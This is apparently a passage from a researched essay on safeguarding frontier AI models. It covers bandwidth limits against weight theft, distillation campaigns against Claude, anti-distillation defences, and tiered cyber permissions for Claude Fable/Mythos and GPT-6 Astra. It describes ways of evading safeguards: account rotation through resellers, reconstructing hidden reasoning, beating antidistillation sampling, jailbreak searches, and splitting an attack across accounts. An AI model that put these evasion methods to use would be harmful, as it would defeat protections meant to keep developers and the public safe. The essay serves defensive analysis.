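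Work on the deeper layers is still mostly theoretical. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied attention, the component that determines which earlier tokens matter. They proved that an attacker can recover the weights of a single attention unit, or "head", exactly, using a number of queries proportional to the square of its width. The proof assumes the attacker can input any numbers and read an exact numerical result, whereas a real user can send only tokens. Large language models have several heads in parallel, and different weights can then produce identical outputs, so queries can't identify the weights in general.

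A thief doesn't need the original weights, since any weights that produce identical outputs would do. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves that a program can efficiently learn a model's behaviour from its scores, without recovering its weights, if scores over long passages have the same kind of low-dimensional structure as scores for one token. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found approximately this structure in real models, but the fit was much looser than the proof requires. Their demonstration imitated a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. Copying a model's behaviour from its ordinary text answers, without access to scores, is already practical.

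### A limit on outgoing data

A thief who reaches the weights file doesn't need this mathematics. But the file is very large, so limiting the volume of outgoing data works much better against theft than against queries. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes. A terabyte takes about 12 days to leave a data centre at one megabyte a second, and about three years at ten kilobytes a second.

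The delay matters because the defender may notice the theft before it is complete. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models this with a constant daily chance of detection, *p*. A theft that takes *T* days then succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. With an illustrative *p* of 1%, the results for a one-terabyte model are as follows.

| Outgoing rate | How far the thief compresses the file | Time | Chance of finishing undetected |
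|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB per second | not at all | 12 days | 89% |
| 10 KB per second | not at all | 1,157 days | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 KB per second | 16-fold | 72 days | 48% |
| 10 KB per second | 100-fold | 12 days | 89% |

Part of a weight file is also nearly useless to a thief who is interrupted while copying it, whereas someone interrupted after stealing 48 pages of a book can still read those pages.

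As with snippet view, opening more accounts doesn't raise the limit, because it applies to the total bytes leaving the building, whoever receives them. The Second Circuit considered only how likely a theft of Google's scans was, whereas a limit on outgoing data also reduces how much a successful intruder can take in a given time.

Anthropic introduced such limits on outgoing traffic in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes them as "preliminary" and as one of more than 100 security controls. Other controls require two people to authorize access to the weights and allow staff computers to run only approved programs. Anthropic's systems can also block outgoing traffic that looks unusual. The company expected eventually to set the limits low enough that a thief who had broken into much of its network would still struggle to copy the weights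 before being detected. It didn't publish the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long stealing Claude's weights would take.

A 2024 report on securing weights by RAND, an American research institute, treated limits on outgoing data as a defence. It also proposed five security levels, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out what that level would require. Developers would keep the weights in an isolated "enclave" and cap its outgoing traffic with hardware, so that the cap holds even if an intruder controls the software and nobody detects the theft. The standard is not evidence that any company meets these requirements.

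### How much text has to leave

The SL5 standard assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs its users need, which is far from obvious for a popular service. In one of Brown and colleagues' scenarios, an average user receives ten pages of text a day, about 30 kilobytes. A limit of ten kilobytes a second allows 864 megabytes a day, enough for about 29,000 such users. A service with 100 million of them must send about three terabytes of text a day, several times the size of the model. Images, voice and video would add much more.

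The developer can divide the service among many enclaves, each with its own copy of the model and its own low limit. But a thief who gets into 100 enclaves can take a different hundredth of the file from each, which cuts the time needed from three years to 12 days. Limited preview has the same weakness, because a reader can get around its limit with extra cookies.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes compressing the outputs instead. Ordinary language compresses very well, so a developer could serve the same users under a tighter limit. In the most restrictive version, the strongest model sends out only its answers to very short questions from a weaker model outside, and the weaker model writes the reply that the user sees.

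Thieves can also compress a model's weights, and may be able to shrink them further than companies do. Companies shrink weights two- to fourfold to run models cheaply, but their compressed models have to work quickly. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, then retrained it on about 0.01% as much text as its developer had used. It lost only 1.6% on a standard test of knowledge. Random weights given the same retraining did no better than guessing, so the compressed file had clearly preserved what the model knew.

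The researchers call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. Their suggestion that larger models might shrink 100-fold or more is much less certain, because it is based mainly on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not on running a repaired model. Still, a developer should probably calculate its limits from the compressed size, because thieves gain an advantage if they shrink the weights sixteenfold while the developer shrinks its outputs only tenfold.

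Checking the content of the traffic helps more. A thief who has to hide the weights inside normal-looking answers can use only a small part of each answer, and if that part is a hundredth, the theft takes a hundred times as long. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that nothing leave the server unless it answers a request from outside, and that developers verify who is sending requests. Brown and colleagues favour adding a hidden watermark to the weights, which is cheap and fairly robust. The watermark can help a company prove that a model was stolen, but not recover it.

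### Insiders and small secrets

A limit on network traffic does not stop someone who can walk out with a storage drive, and Brown and colleagues exclude this case from their calculations. Anthropic's two-party authorization rule makes it harder for one employee to act alone. But its 2025 safeguards covered only criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, and put "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope, according to the company policy quoted in a critical post, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*. These excluded insiders are presumably among the people most able to get around a bandwidth limit, by changing it or by copying the file from inside.

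Smaller files also get less protection. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes, which can be copied out in under three weeks even at ten kilobytes a second. At that speed, ten megabytes of training code, which might save a competitor months of work, takes 17 minutes. Google dealt with the same problem in dictionaries by showing none of their text, but a company can't do that with its code because its own engineers need to read it.

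## Copying a model's abilities by distillation

Someone who can't steal a model's weights can still train another model to do what it does. In distillation, the copier collects answers from a stronger model, called the teacher, and uses them to train a second model, called the student. The student has different weights, and often far fewer of them, but this hardly matters to a copier who only wants a model that can write code or solve equations.

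AI companies also routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Distillation becomes contentious when a competitor does it to a hosted model, because OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their models' answers to train rival models.

### From questions to a student model

The process has four steps:

1. Choose the prompts. They can come from exams, programming contests or internet forums, or another model can write them.
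2. Send them to the teacher and save the answers. If the teacher shows its reasoning trace, the working it writes before the answer, save that too.
3. If possible, check the answers and discard the bad ones. This is easy for a sum and hard for an essay.
4. Train the student to predict each saved answer, token by token, when it sees the prompt.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes a small example of distillation that reporters found while reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method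 is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly. The original model's developer can't recover answers already collected by closing the copier's account.

"Distillation" used to mean something narrower. In the original method, from 2015, the student learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible output. Companies that host models rarely release these probabilities, so people copying a model today usually train the student on the teacher's text instead. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, suggests in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, that "synthetic data" would be a better name.

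Someone distilling a model can ask it for exactly the kind of example the student needs, while someone piecing together a book from Google Books has to take whatever strip contains the search term. The order of the answers doesn't matter much, so the scattering that Leval noted in Google's snippets wouldn't protect a model's developer. The collection doesn't have to be complete either, because the student generalizes. After training on thousands of solved equations, it can solve equations that nobody sent to the teacher.

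The copy doesn't have to be exact. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes a distinction researchers drew in 2020 between matching a model's answers on ordinary inputs and matching them even on inputs designed to cause mistakes. A competitor needs only the first, and would rather not copy the teacher's mistakes.

### What blocking 22% of answers would do

If a developer imitated snippet view's permanent block by refusing a random 22% of requests, a copier who wanted 10,000 answers would have to send about 12,800 requests. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) gives a price of $173 for 10,000 exchanges with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, so the extra requests would cost at most about $49. The service would also refuse more than one in five requests from honest customers.

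A copier who didn't replace the missing answers would probably lose very little, as long as the remaining answers taught the same skills. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions, then trained one student model on all of them and another on a random half. The students averaged 41.9% and 41.6% respectively on eight tests of mathematics, code and science, a difference within the margin of error. The procedure collected up to 16 answers to each question, so nearly every question would still have had some answers in the smaller set.

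Blocking a whole subject would do more to prevent copying. If a hosted model never answers questions about virology, nobody can collect virology answers from it, however many accounts they open. Like the permanent block in Google Books' snippet view, this restriction would apply to everyone, including honest virologists. It's also a poor way to protect programming or mathematics, because customers pay for those abilities.

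### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What it targeted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Writing code as an agent; using and coordinating tools |
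| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning as an agent and using tools; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; interpreting images |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers; harmless substitutes for politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the companies used resellers, which spread requests across large networks of accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Greg Duffy used the same trick in 2005 with his queue of cookies, though not on a commercial scale.

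Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, partly from internet addresses and data attached to the requests. It says some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this evidence. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

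DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest but perhaps the most inventive. In some prompts, DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to it. In others, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that it could use the grades to train its own model.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but over three months this would be about seven a day, fewer than many programmers would send. But Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so its accounts must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. Because exchanges can also be long, a developer might do better to count tokens.

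With a limit of 667 exchanges per account, 16 million exchanges take about 24,000 accounts. Halving the limit to 333 raises this to about 48,000, which is only a nuisance for a reseller that already runs 20,000. Extra accounts stop helping someone copy a book once every page has been copied, but they can always collect more answers from a model. The limit barely affects a smaller project, because eight accounts with 667 exchanges each would be enough to collect 5,000 answers like those from o1.

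A single request also shows very little about whether the sender is trying to distill the model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Any business might send that prompt, and it looks suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

### Six companies named, and the replies

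According to Lawfare, Google made a similar complaint, citing a case that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, and OpenAI said it had also been a victim. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that in April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told federal agencies that mostly China-based actors were using proxy accounts to copy American models.

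In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The US agencies said the Chinese government was likely aware of this. They described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement" to it. They also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

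According to the advisory, the companies avoid limits by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers, using several routes to each model, and switching automatically to another when a provider blocks one. The agencies say Moonshot obtained a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 and used it to train Kimi K3.

The advisory's lists of distilled models contain some odd entries. The DeepSeek list, which covers late 2024 to mid-2025, includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, neither of which was public before August 2025. The Moonshot list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These errors don't refute the main accusation, which fits what Anthropic reported, but they are a reason not to rely on the lists.

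Chinese officials had already responded in July, in talks with US Commerce Department officials in Chengdu. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. They are right that distillation is a standard technique. A LawAI commentary notes that Kratsios himself has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models. Distillation isn't illegal, and Lambert worries in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that phrases like "distillation attacks" will make people associate a common research method with crime. But distillation can still involve fraudulent accounts, which the officials didn't address in their reply.

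The other dispute is about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A memo from Fudan University describes the American accusations as an effort to keep access to frontier AI aligned with America's interests.

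Lambert's estimates from February favour the milder view, at least for the campaigns Anthropic described. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. One stage of training for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, used about 20 billion tokens of such data. He thought Moonshot and MiniMax had collected enough to improve a model meaningfully, but he did not consider the data a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' success.

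The agencies may have better evidence than they published. But a long list of distilled models shows only that the companies collected a lot of answers, not how good their models would have been without those answers. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation altogether would set some companies back temporarily, and that the independent ones would suffer most because they have less data of their own.

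### How much of an ability transfers

Controlled experiments provide clearer evidence, though most use small student models. Guha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.2 million reasoning examples from QwQ-32B, an open-weight teacher model.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.0% | 53.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 (programming) | 16.3% | 51.7% |
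| JEEBench (Indian engineering entrance exam) | 33.9% | 72.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice (expert questions from many fields) | 12.7% | 10.2% |

The first three results show large gains in real ability, since a student can't solve competition problems by imitating the teacher's tone. But the student, trained on examples from mathematics, code and science, did not improve on the broad test of expert knowledge in the last row. Both scores on that test are so low that the small drop probably means nothing.

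Far fewer examples can still improve a student model. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, a student model scored 67.0% on a mathematics test after 5,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini, 77.6% after 10,000 and 80.8% after 15,000. On JEEBench, the scores were 38.8%, 43.7% and 44.5%. On both tests, the second 5,000 queries raised the score much more than the third.

Researchers disagree about how soon additional examples stop helping. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) found that more examples of reasoning kept improving the student model even when they were picked at random, contrary to the "less is more" theory that a small, careful selection is enough. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), two students improved steadily as the training set grew from 16,500 to 88,900 examples, but the gains at the largest sizes were only 0.3% to 0.4%.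 Both findings could hold if a small model soon learns most of what it can from a narrow set of problems but keeps learning for much longer from a broader set. Tens of thousands of answers might therefore be enough for someone who wants to copy only a narrow ability.

The best model isn't always the best teacher. QwQ-32B scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 on several tests, including by 23 points on JEEBench, yet models trained on its answers did better on average than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's. Lambert notes that answers from a particular teacher sometimes make a student worse for no obvious reason, so copying a model well is a research problem.

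In 2023 there was more doubt that distillation worked. Stanford had trained Alpaca on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, and the developers of Vicuna, another student model, said it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande and colleagues then argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that such students picked up the teacher's style without its underlying ability. According to *AI-assisted annotations*, a set of online reading notes, the gap between student and teacher barely closed on tasks unlike the training examples. The newer results rebut the paper's argument for mathematics and code, where long worked solutions give the student a method to learn and tests can check the answer, but the warning about unfamiliar tasks has held up better.

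Lambert gives another reason to expect an incomplete copy. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. The student has to make these attempts itself. The teacher's answers can't replace them, so the copier still needs a great deal of computing power. With good further training, though, a student can overtake its teacher. Lambert thinks this happened at Anthropic when Claude Sonnet, which he believes learned from the larger Claude Opus, was for a time the better model.

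A partial copy may be enough to do harm. Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, and that publishing its weights would spread its abilities beyond anyone's control. The argument is plausible for hacking, which draws on the coding skills the three companies were after. It's less convincing for biological weapons, because none of the targets Anthropic listed involved them.

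### Hiding the reasoning

The most common defence is to withhold the reasoning trace. OpenAI shows only a summary of the reasoning for its o-series models, and Anthropic does the same for Claude 4. Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning, and Lambert thinks this was probably because it feared distillation.

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested nine changes to a teacher model's answers, training each student model on 10,000 answers. Removing the working from the answers cut the student's score on a mathematics test from 67.8% to 31.4%, but its programming score rose slightly, from 91.5% to 93.9%. Jiang suggests that this change didn't hurt programming because a finished program already contains its own logic.

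With the defence in place, the teacher's own mathematics score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, though this probably overstates the harm to honest users. In Jiang's set-up, the teacher wrote its full solution before the defence removed the working, so a correct final answer should have survived. The size of the drop suggests that the removal step often lost or damaged the answer too, which may also explain part of the harm to the student. A commercial service that hides its reasoning properly still gives customers the right answer, but they can't see where a wrong one came from.

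Copiers also have ways to recover reasoning that a model doesn't show. DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct it. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* describes student models that learned from a model showing only summaries and answers. Training directly on the summaries sometimes gave worse results than training on answers alone (one student's JEEBench score was 1.6%, against 27.6%), but the paper's method of supplying the missing steps made the summaries useful.

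### Altering the answers

A developer could instead change the answers so that a student model learns less from them. Most of Jiang's attempts at this had almost no effect. Having another model paraphrase every answer left the student's mathematics score between 63.4% and 69.4%, with the heaviest paraphrasing giving the best result. Replacing 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones lowered the student's score from 67.8% to 66.6%, but it also lowered the teacher's mathematics score for honest users by nearly a quarter.

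These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because Jiang's student may have learned little mathematics from its teacher, which would leave the defence little to remove. Guha and colleagues measured what appears to be the same student at 70.8% on the same mathematics test before any distillation, though test conditions differ between laboratories.

A more sophisticated method, antidistillation sampling, steers the teacher toward words that a model predicts will harm a student. Its inventors reported that students lost about 40% of their accuracy when the teacher lost 20%. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, using 5,231 school mathematics problems and a slightly more active copier. The copier recovered much of the lost accuracy by deleting the repetitive passages that the method produces. At the three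 mildest settings, it recovered nearly all of the loss by asking again when an answer was wrong, with a limit of twice as many requests as problems.

But honest customers also ask again when an answer is wrong. If a defence makes more answers wrong, the developer has to allow everyone more attempts, and a copier can use them too. Libon and colleagues also found that the defence barely worked if the copier could supply the first word of each answer. Some services let customers do this. Anthropic removed the feature from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards, for honest customers as well as copiers.

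*Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) proposes changing the style of a model's answers only when a query looks malicious, so most people would still get the original answers. The three US agencies similarly advise companies to "subtly alter responses" for suspected copiers.

This depends on identifying the right accounts. Imagine a service with a million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones, and a detector that catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts but also flags 1% of the honest ones. It flags 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones, so nearly a third of the accounts that get altered answers are honest. Their users are also the least likely to notice. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for checking whether a provider is tampering with its answers, while a small business asking about a spreadsheet has no such system.

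Developers can also reroute suspect requests to a weaker model. An honest customer then gets a weaker answer but not a sabotaged one, and the developer can openly disclose the switch. It is less clear how well this protects the stronger model, because a weaker model can be more useful to copy from. QwQ-32B, for example, was a better teacher model than the stronger DeepSeek-R1. Still, MiniMax's rush to the newest Claude suggests that copiers care which model they get.

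### Linking accounts and checking identities

Anthropic also tries to identify the copier behind the accounts. It looks for shared payment methods, matching patterns and coordinated timing, all of which it saw in DeepSeek's traffic, and shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers. If this works, the developer can count what a whole group of accounts has collected, so opening another account no longer resets the limit.

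Detecting coordinated copying requires the developer to compare what thousands of customers ask, when they ask it and how they pay. This raises the same privacy problem as Google Books' page limits, and people tell chatbots things that a record of opened pages would not reveal. Innocent groups can look coordinated too, as 300 students might if they sent variations of one prompt on the same evening for a university course. Resellers mix copiers' requests with other people's, so banning a network also cuts off customers who may not know they are using fraudulent accounts.

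Identity checks make each account harder to get. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. If a convincing false identity costs $50 and allows 667 exchanges, it adds about 7.5 cents to each exchange, and halving the number of exchanges allowed doubles that to 15 cents. At 7.5 cents, 16 million exchanges would require $1.2 million worth of identities. That would deter a student project but perhaps not a company trying to match a frontier model, and someone who wanted only 5,000 answers would need $400. Strict checks are also likely to exclude honest people who lack the right documents or an institution to vouch for them.

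Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to fully prevent distillation through scattered accounts. A company that considered the risk extreme could stop selling API access and offer its best models only in its own products, but he doubts any leading developer will give up such a basic service. Ending API access would shut out every business that builds on it, and would still leave open premium subscriptions as a route for distillation. According to the three agencies, Chinese companies already buy these subscriptions in bulk.

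## One model with different permissions: Claude Fable and Mythos, and GPT-6 Astra

Copying a model takes thousands of its answers, but a single successful attempt is enough to break into a company's network. To prevent break-ins and other serious harm, Anthropic and OpenAI restrict what their best models will do more than how much people can use them. Each company offers one model with permissions that depend on the subject of the request and who is asking.

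### Fable and Mythos

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two names for the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable, but only a small group of network defenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos. Since April, Anthropic had restricted an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organizations of this kind through a programme called Project Glasswing, because that model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

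The main difference between Fable and Mythos is a set of classifiers that only Fable has, according to Anthropic's documentation for developers. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers it instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Opus 4.8 can't reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests. Fable also gives worse answers about building cutting-edge AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. That restriction may protect Anthropic's business as well as the public.

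At launch, the classifiers rerouted requests in fewer than 5% of sessions, but how often a customer encountered them depended on their work. Anthropic had set Fable to reroute most requests related to biology and chemistry, not just those about weapons, so a biochemist would notice the classifiers constantly, while an accountant might never do so.

Anthropic lifts the restrictions separately for each subject. Glasswing members got the model without its cybersecurity restrictions. A planned programme for biologists would remove the biology and chemistry restrictions but keep the cybersecurity ones. Customers can't pay more for a higher tier, since Fable and Mythos both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

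The classifiers did well in Anthropic's own tests. According to the system card, the developer's report on its tests of a new model, Fable performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, because the classifiers caught the requests and Opus answered them. When Anthropic blocked the requests instead of rerouting them, Fable made no progress. But nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in that test. In a separate exercise, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting around the safeguards for many kinds of request, and didn't find one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to prevent completely, but it hopes to make them so slow and expensive that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

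This design depends on a fallback model that is too weak to do serious harm. If Fable keeps improving while its fallback has to stay that weak, the gap between what vetted organizations and the public can do in the restricted subjects will widen with each release.

Anthropic kept the arrangement for version 5.2, released on November 9. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model, with Fable open to all users. Anthropic also lowered the price to $8 and $40 per million tokens, still the same for both. The larger change since April is that organizations with a suitable project can now apply for Mythos through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program, both recently expanded. Anthropic previously added partners itself from time to time.

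### OpenAI's tiers for security work

OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company couldn't rely on the wording of a request. "Find vulnerabilities in my code" might come from a programmer who plans to fix the flaws or someone who plans to exploit them. OpenAI therefore decided to also consider who was asking.

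By June, OpenAI had three levels of access. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as analysing malware. A specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for authorized attacks, in which a company pays experts to break into its systems and report how they got in. In August, OpenAI reorganized the two upper levels as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

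GPT-6 Astra put more strain on this system. In *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time. A model reaches this level if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from a general goal. In OpenAI's tests, Astra built a chain of exploits that took control of a computer when its browser opened a single file. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

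OpenAI then released Astra to a limited set of Daybreak organizations on September 3, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). By November, OpenAI listed the following permissions.

| Model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (cheaper models) | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
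| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, verify their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. They must also give up password and text-message sign-in. OpenAI also considers the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, so meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval.

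Organizations go through a longer process, which OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out:

1. The organization describes its work on an intake form.
2. Persona, an identity-verification company, checks the business.
3. OpenAI reviews whether the organization is suitable and approves it for Blue, Red, both or neither.
4. An administrator chooses which employees or projects may use the looser settings. Red also requires the organization to manage sign-ins centrally.

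Even then, the looser settings are off until someone turns them on. Members may use them only on systems they own or have permission to test, and can't resell the access or build it into a product for customers. By default, OpenAI also accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved IP addresses.

### What a higher tier unlocks

Permissions greatly affect what a model will do. The table shows the share of test requests that each model completed, using figures from August and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

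| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a program proving that a flaw can be exploited | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulate an attack to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Advanced requests, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login | 1.5% | 2.0% | – | 3.5% |

Blue unlocks the first two kinds of work but hardly affects the third. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue removes the system-level safeguards, which check requests and answers from outside the model, but GPT-5.6 Sol's training still makes it refuse the riskiest requests. For Red, OpenAI trained a variant, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less, and it completed 95% of the advanced requests. Unlike Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's top tier can therefore involve different weights as well as different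 permissions.

One caveat to the last column is that OpenAI tested Astra with Blue permissions and planned to offer them, but by November Blue members still had only the standard safeguards on Astra. To prove that a flaw is exploitable, a defender without Red approval has to use a weaker model, such as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI says it is working on extending the looser settings to Blue.

Astra also has an unadvertised lower tier. OpenAI trained the model with a stricter set of refusals that it can switch on for accounts it considers risky. With these settings on, Astra refuses most of the ambiguous security requests it would normally accept.

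### Sorting by user and subject

None of these tiers sets a quota for hacking help. A member of the public can ask Fable any number of questions about tax law, but the classifiers are meant to reroute even the first question about breaking into a server. The only limit on the amount of usage in Anthropic's June announcement concerned capacity. Anthropic expected more demand than it could easily meet, so subscribers could use Fable at no extra cost until June 22 and would then have to buy credits.

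After the developer closes an attacker's account, the attacker can open another ordinary account and keep looking for a jailbreak, although extra accounts don't themselves unlock restricted subjects.

Trusted accounts are a greater weakness, because one that is stolen or held by a dishonest user can do things that even many ordinary accounts can't. OpenAI lists compromised trusted users as a threat, which helps explain the security keys. A key makes an account much harder to steal, but it doesn't stop an approved user who lies about the purpose of the work.

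Another weakness, which OpenAI acknowledges in the system card, is that someone could combine individually permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into something harmful. An attacker might use one account to ask how a program handles passwords and another to request an ordinary network tool. No single request looks alarming, so a classifier has to analyze several together to detect the attack, perhaps from accounts with no obvious connection.

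Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on Mythos-class models, including traffic from business customers, partly to detect attacks that extend over many requests. It promises not to train new models on this data, logs every time an employee looks at it, and says it will delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases. These promises matter to business customers because their conversations with a model may include their source code.

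### Could a spending limit do the same job?

In December, AISI reported a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

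These prices don't apply to a real company, because AISI had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. An attack on an alert defender would presumably cost more. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience now, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

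Suppose OpenAI dropped its restrictions on hacking and gave each account a spending limit instead. With a limit of $168, the median cost of a run, about half of the runs would finish. If three accounts each tried once from scratch, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 88% (1 − 0.5³).

In practice, the second account wouldn't have to start over, because the attacker could give it the first account's notes and would still have any access already gained to the victim's network. With a limit of $40, an attack of median cost would then take five accounts. If each false identity cost $50, the total would rise from $168 to $418, still little compared with what a criminal could demand from a large company.

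A $40 limit would also severely restrict honest customers. At Fable 5.2's prices, $40 buys one million output tokens, which a company with several agents rewriting its software could use up quickly.

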